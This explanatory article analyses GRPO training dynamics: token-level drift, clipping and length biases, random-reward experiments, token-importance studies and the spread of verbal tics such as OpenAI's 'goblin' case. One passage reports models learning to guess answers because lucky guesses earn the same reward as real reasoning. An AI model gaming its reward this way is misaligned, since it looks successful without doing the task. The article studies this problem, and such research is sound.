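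To test whether the dominance of unlikely tokens is harmful, Yang and colleagues multiplied each token's advantage by $\alpha p+1-\alpha$, where $p$ is the token's probability. With $\alpha=0.3$, a very unlikely token keeps about 70% of its advantage and a token with probability 1 keeps all of it. This improved GRPO's performance on the puzzles by 35.9% with a 3-billion-parameter model. On math problems with Qwen2.5-7B, the average score rose by only about one point, from 39.0 to 40.0 on one training set and from 39.8 to 41.1 on another. Leaving the likely tokens out of the loss made results much worse, even though their gradients are small.

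The correction introduces a small bias of its own, because the weight now depends on the token drawn. Incidental choices tilt towards the likelier option when the model is doing better than the baseline, and towards the less likely option when it is doing worse.

### Chance in a finite group

Suppose a model opens half of its responses with "First" and half with "Let me", and succeeds half the time with either. Suppose also that a group of four has two responses with each opening, and that two of the four are correct. The correct responses get an advantage of +1 and the incorrect ones get −1. The two successes can fall among the four responses in six equally likely ways. The table gives the resulting push on the log-odds of "First", which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "Let me".

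| Correct responses | Chance | Push on "First" |
|---|---|---|
| Both that open with "First" | 1 in 6 | +0.5 |
| One with each opening | 4 in 6 | 0 |
| Both that open with "Let me" | 1 in 6 | −0.5 |

The average update to the opening's probability is zero, but one group in three changes it by chance. Suppose the first such group raises the probability of "First" from 50% to 55%. The next group starts from 55%, and its average update is again zero because the model still succeeds equally often after both openings. Nothing in the advantage term pulls the probability back to 50%, and later chance updates are as likely to add to the drift as to undo it.

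For a group of $G$ responses with both successes and failures, GRPO's normalized advantages have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the opening is incidental, the variance of its push is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{G}$$

With $p=0.5$, the typical push is 0.25 in a group of four and 0.125 in a group of sixteen. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares this effect to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene variant is in a finite population. It finds that the fluctuations around GRPO's average path are proportional to the learning rate and inversely proportional to the square root of the group size.

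Over a long run, random drift builds up, but so do the effects of real differences in success rate. With groups of sixteen and a learning rate that moves the log-odds by 0.1 for each unit of push, an incidental opening typically drifts from 50% to about 60% or 40% after 1,000 groups. If "First" led to success 51% of the time and "Let me" 49%, the probability of "First" would rise to about 72% over the same period. The effect of this two-point difference exceeds the typical drift after roughly 160 groups. Even after 10,000 groups, drift still outweighs differences of less than about a quarter of a percentage point. Averaging each update over more prompts makes the random steps smaller, but does not pull the probability back towards its starting point.

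Drift also slows as a word's probability approaches 0 or 1. At a probability of 0.99, the typical push is a fifth of its size at 0.5. A word that has fallen to a probability of 0.001 appears in only about one group of sixteen in 63, so training rarely produces evidence that the word works equally well. In the Wright–Fisher model, the standard mathematical account of genetic drift, one variant eventually takes over and the others disappear for good. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) applies the Wright–Fisher model to language models retrained on their own output, where rare words can vanish irreversibly. The loss is less final in GRPO, because a language model never gives a word a probability of exactly zero.

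The penalty for diverging from the reference model and an entropy bonus both pull an incidental word back towards its original probability. Developers who switch off the penalty lose its protection. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that policies in several fields often collapse onto a few of many equally rewarded solutions. Drift would produce such a collapse, but other mechanisms, including clipping, can also cause it.

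### Unequal weights on a shared opening

The averaging rule can push a token even when every response in the group contains it. Take the group of four from the earlier sections, with correct responses of 100 and 300 tokens and wrong ones of 200 and 600, and suppose all four open with the same word. Because the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, equal token weights cancel to zero. Per-response averaging leaves a remainder:

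$$\frac14\left(\frac1{100}+\frac1{300}-\frac1{200}-\frac1{600}\right)=+0.0017$$

The opening becomes more likely only because the correct responses are shorter. If the lengths were swapped, the remainder would be −0.0017. Fontana and colleagues prove that, in general, the push on a shared prefix is the sum of each response's advantage times its weight. They call the remainder a systematic bias.

The +0.0017 remainder does not systematically favor a truly incidental opening word. A different opening would have been followed by the same mix of lengths and results, so it would get the same push on average, and a push common to all candidates cancels. The remainder only adds noise, raising whichever openings the model happens to sample. It becomes a bias only if the opening affects the length or success of what follows, as the section on length bias describes.

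Simoni, Fontana and colleagues (2025) warn in *GTPO* about the case where correct responses are longer, which makes the average push on shared tokens negative. Every group then lowers the probability of formatting tokens that the format requires, such as the tag that opens the reasoning. Suppose the model writes the tag 99% of the time and every draw at that point gets an average push of $-c$. In 100 responses, the 99 with the tag lower its log-odds by a total of $99\times0.01c=0.99c$. The one response without the tag gets the same penalty, but the penalty has a much larger effect because the token drawn was unlikely, and it raises the tag's log-odds by $0.99c$. The tag's probability therefore falls in many small steps and recovers in rare large ones, so a short run could end before the recovery.

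The evidence that this happens in practice is indirect. Simoni and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model on GSM8K with GRPO. The formatting reward rose at first, then fell below 9 out of 10 after about 580 steps with a weak reference penalty and about 750 steps with the usual one. Entropy rose sharply at the same time, so the model was becoming less certain in general. Qwen2.5-3B did not have this problem.

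Their remedy finds tokens at the start or end of a response that correct and wrong responses share in the same position, then drops the negative updates on them and doubles the positive ones. Used alone, it beat GRPO for about 2,500 steps and then fell behind. The rule helps the tags, but it also favors whatever is common, because an opening that several responses share gets no negative updates while a rare one still does. An incidental phrase that is already frequent would therefore become steadily more likely, which ordinary GRPO does not cause on average.

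*DaGRPO* (2025) also treats shared tokens as a problem. When a correct and a wrong response contain the same token after the same text, their gradients for that token oppose each other, which the paper describes as a tug-of-war that makes training oscillate. But a single update depends only on the sum of these gradients, and that sum should be near zero for a token that made no difference to the outcome.

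### Clipping and the likelier choice

Clipping limits the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, which restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones. *DAPO* gives an example with a clip range of 0.2. If a token starts at a probability of 0.01, the objective stops rewarding increases once it passes 0.012. For a token that starts at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops it from rising. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* concludes that unlikely behaviors become relatively less likely.

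A calculation with two tokens shows how this can favor an incidental token. Let the old probabilities be 0.9 and 0.1, and let the advantages be +1 or −1 at random, so that neither token is better. On the first step, every ratio is 1 and the average push is zero. Suppose a chance step then moves the probabilities, and training continues on the same batch:

- If the likely token has risen to 0.93, its rival has fallen to 0.07, below its lower limit of 0.08. The objective ignores wrong responses that contain the rival but still counts correct ones. The average push favors the rival with a strength of 0.033.
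- If the likely token has fallen to 0.87, its rival has risen to 0.13, above its upper limit of 0.12. Now only the wrong responses with the rival count, and the average push favors the likely token with a strength of 0.057.

Clipping counteracts the change in both cases, but it restores the likely token almost twice as strongly as the less likely one. Over many batches, this asymmetry moves probability to the token that was already more likely. This effect requires several updates on the same batch, so it is absent from setups like that of *DeepSeekMath*, which took one update per batch.

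Momentum makes clipping less precise. Fontana and colleagues prove that AdamW keeps moving the weights after clipping has removed the gradient, because the optimizer carries an average of earlier gradients. With the usual decay of 0.9 per step, the leftover movement can add up to roughly nine times the last step if no new gradient opposes it. Fontana and colleagues suggest dropping clipping, since GRPO-style methods also converge when it is inactive.

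### What random rewards reveal

Training with random rewards makes every token incidental, since no choice changes the chance of a reward, so the true policy gradient is zero. It stays zero after dividing by the response length or the group's standard deviation, because random advantages average zero regardless of the response's content. Only clipping, momentum or some similar departure from the plain gradient can push the model in a particular direction on average.

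*Spurious Rewards* found that such training can nevertheless improve a model's scores greatly. With GRPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, 24.6 from rewards for incorrect answers, and 29.1 from true rewards. The paper attributes this to a bias in GRPO that amplifies habits the model already has, such as writing a solution in the style of a Python program without running it. Qwen2.5-Math does this often and does better on math when it does, so strengthening the habit raises its scores without teaching it anything new.

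Oertell, Zhan and colleagues responded by comparing four algorithms on the same family of models and the MATH dataset. RLOO and REBEL, which follow the policy gradient closely, improved performance with true rewards and left it unchanged with random ones. PPO and GRPO changed performance considerably with random rewards, though the direction varied. GRPO improved the model with one random seed and made it worse with another. In a separate test with two actions that were equally good on average, GRPO drifted towards the action that was more likely at the start, while plain REINFORCE did not.

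The two-action result fits the clipping calculation well. The language model experiment fits it less well, because a consistent bias towards one habit should move scores in the same direction every time. Clipping may cause some habit to be reinforced, with the particular habit determined by chance. RLOO's gradient is just as noisy, so its flat results suggest that drift alone had little effect on accuracy over the length of those runs.

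Researchers still dispute how much clipping contributed to the gains in *Spurious Rewards*. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy rewards, reports that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards, and that the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025. One rival explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems, and training strengthened its recall of memorized solutions. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. According to another account, the clipping bias is too small to carry a signal, and strong models of other families improve too. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the conflicting findings as a sign that these training dynamics are poorly understood.

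Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object to the comparison, arguing that a model trained with reinforcement learning should at least beat the untrained model with better prompting, which requires no training. If a good prompt recovers much of the gain, the training mostly changed the form of the answers. It would still have reinforced incidental tokens, because the rewards contained no information about form either.

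### Phrases that travel with success

Some phrases gain probability because responses that contain them succeed more often. Suppose the model uses a careful method 80% of the time after "First" and 40% of the time after "Let me". If the careful method succeeds in 70% of cases and the alternative in 30%, the chance of success is 62% after "First" and 46% after "Let me". The policy gradient correctly raises the probability of "First". The word may look like an arbitrary opening to a reader, but it is not incidental for the current model because it makes the careful method more likely.

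A phrase that starts out useful can become incidental and still remain common for the rest of training. As training continues, the model may learn to use the careful method 95% of the time after either opening. Success is then equally likely after both, so training stops raising the probability of "First". Nothing lowers it either, so it stays high.

The position of a phrase also matters. A phrase that comes after the decisive step, such as a remark that the result looks right, may appear far more often in correct responses without helping to produce them. This does not bias the update on average, because every candidate word at that point benefits equally from the good step before it. In a small sample, though, the model may draw only one of the candidates, and that one receives all the reinforcement.

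Counting words in winning and losing responses cannot show whether a word helps produce a good solution or only accompanies one. Yang and colleagues counted six kinds of reasoning words in 4,000 responses to logic puzzles. Words of analysis, statement and cause were more frequent in responses with higher rewards, and words of conclusion, assumption and assertion were less frequent. But the count pools easy and hard puzzles. Hard puzzles may need more assumptions and also be answered wrongly more often, so making assumptions need not be a mistake. Yang and colleagues' improved training methods also produced more of the first three kinds of words and fewer of the other three, which is what would happen if the words simply accompany good solutions.

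Lucky guesses are a special case of real correlation with reward. In *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) find that models drift towards guessing because a response that guesses the right answer gets as much credit as one that works it out, especially when a question has few possible answers. On a question with four options, a guess succeeds a quarter of the time, so if the model's reasoning succeeds only 10% of the time, guessing earns more reward on average. Dividing by the group's standard deviation strengthens the effect by giving extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always fails, where a lone success is more likely to be a guess. Their alternative, which removes this dependence on the group, matched GRPO on open-answer math and did better on questions with few possible answers.

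### Measurements of filler and reflection

In *Beyond Uniform Credit*, Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026) measured how much each part of a solution matters. They took 1,467 solutions to GSM8K problems, replaced one span of text at a time with padding, and recorded how far the probability of the model's final answer fell. They classed 10.9% of the 13,737 spans as critical and another 3.5% as distractors, whose removal made the answer more likely. Chains of calculation appeared in 28.3% of the critical spans and 2.5% of the least important ones. Phrases that introduce a variable, such as "let x denote", appeared in 3.7% of the critical spans and 10.1% of the least important ones.

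The distractors were mostly step headings and restatements of the problem, and 76% of them came from wrong solutions. But wrong solutions supplied 83% of all spans, so distractors were slightly more common in correct solutions, at about 4.9% of spans against 3.2%. This does not support the paper's suggestion that verbose text goes with failure. The more direct worry is that uniform credit reinforces distractors in correct solutions, though it also penalizes them in wrong ones. The masking test does not show which effect is larger.

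Their training results give a rough measure of the problem's size. Giving more weight to important spans raised GSM8K accuracy by 0.8 to 1.1 points over the DAPO algorithm with three small models, and the final gain was statistically significant for one of them. The reverse experiment gave the least important span in each solution a weight of 4 and the most important one 0.5, which lowered accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.8 points over 500 steps. On a code-generation benchmark, the weighting gave no consistent benefit, perhaps because many parts of a program have to be right at once.

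Masking also doesn't show whether wording is incidental. A calculation may be essential even if the choice between two ways of writing it makes no difference. A filler phrase may carry no useful information but still steer the model towards a better method. Deciding whether a phrase is incidental requires sampling many completions, as VinePPO does, after the phrase and after alternatives to it at the same point.

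To look for important tokens, *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (He, Wu and Wang, 2026) sampled 400 responses to competition problems and had the model recompute each response's token probabilities, once after reading extravagant praise of the solution and once after reading harsh criticism of it. More than 80% of the tokens hardly changed in probability under either message. Among the tokens that changed under both, over 90% moved in the same direction, so the changes did not separate good steps from bad ones. The words that moved most were "But", "So", "Let", "Wait" and "Therefore", while digits and mathematical symbols moved least.

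These connecting words probably occur where the model is undecided between several continuations. If so, they also get the largest updates in ordinary training, because their probabilities are well below 1. To test whether these words get too much credit, He and colleagues reduced their credit by up to 20% and gave the difference to other tokens. Average accuracy on five competition benchmarks rose from 49.0 with GRPO to 53.7 for Qwen3-1.7B, and from 71.2 to 73.3 for Qwen3-4B.

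Two other results weaken the gain as evidence that GRPO reinforces surface words at the expense of content. Increasing the credit of the same words by up to 20% also improved on GRPO, although by less than reducing it did. When the maximum reduction was 50% or more, training collapsed, with rewards near zero and much shorter responses. Words such as "Wait" and "But" evidently help hold a long argument together, even if the model could often replace one with another.

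In another experiment from the same paper, He and colleagues changed the sign of the advantage for some of the tokens whose probability changed most when the model was given the correct answer. These tokens got a positive advantage if their probability rose and a negative one if it fell, whether or not the response was correct. This reversed the sign for only 1.5% to 5% of all tokens. The probability of surface words mostly rose, so they were reinforced in correct and wrong responses alike. Within about 30 updates, the model was repeating words like "the" and "but" up to the length limit of 20,480 tokens. Under ordinary broadcasting, the sign depends on the outcome, so wrong responses penalize the same words that correct ones reinforce.

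Self-reflection is the behavior developers most often take as a sign of learning. Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses with and without self-reflective phrases on the same questions. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate, which is about what we would expect if reflection had no effect. But a model is likely to reflect when a response is already going badly. If "Wait" raises the chance of success from 30% to 40% in those cases, responses that contain it will still be less accurate than responses that went smoothly from the start. The comparison therefore rules out a large, general benefit from reflection, but not a useful one in those cases.

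### Phrases that spread during training

Outside mathematics, readers often notice a model's favored phrases before anyone studies where they came from. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the situation requires. Identifying one requires a comparison with human writing of the same kind and purpose, since a frequent word may simply suit the genre. A tic can come from several parts of training. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) cites Juzek and Ward, who investigated the overuse of "delve" and "intricate" and found no evidence that model architecture, sampling method or raw training data caused it. Their results were consistent with a role for training on human preferences, but they left the question open.

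OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one word much further. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and later models used it even more. A playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions. OpenAI then compared outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", which is close to the comparison GRPO makes within a group. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs that contained the words.

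The goblin mentions began under the Nerdy prompt, and they were not incidental there because the reward itself favored them. It may have favored creature metaphors directly, or a playful style that happened to include them, and broadcasting would raise the word's probability in either case. Surprisingly, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt, where that reward did not apply. The habit spread to those samples because the model uses the same weights with and without the prompt.

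Later supervised fine-tuning can also reinforce the habit. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data, and describes a loop in which a model is trained to imitate its own outputs. GPT-5.5 used the words more than its predecessor, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI also added an instruction to its coding tool's prompt to suppress the habit.
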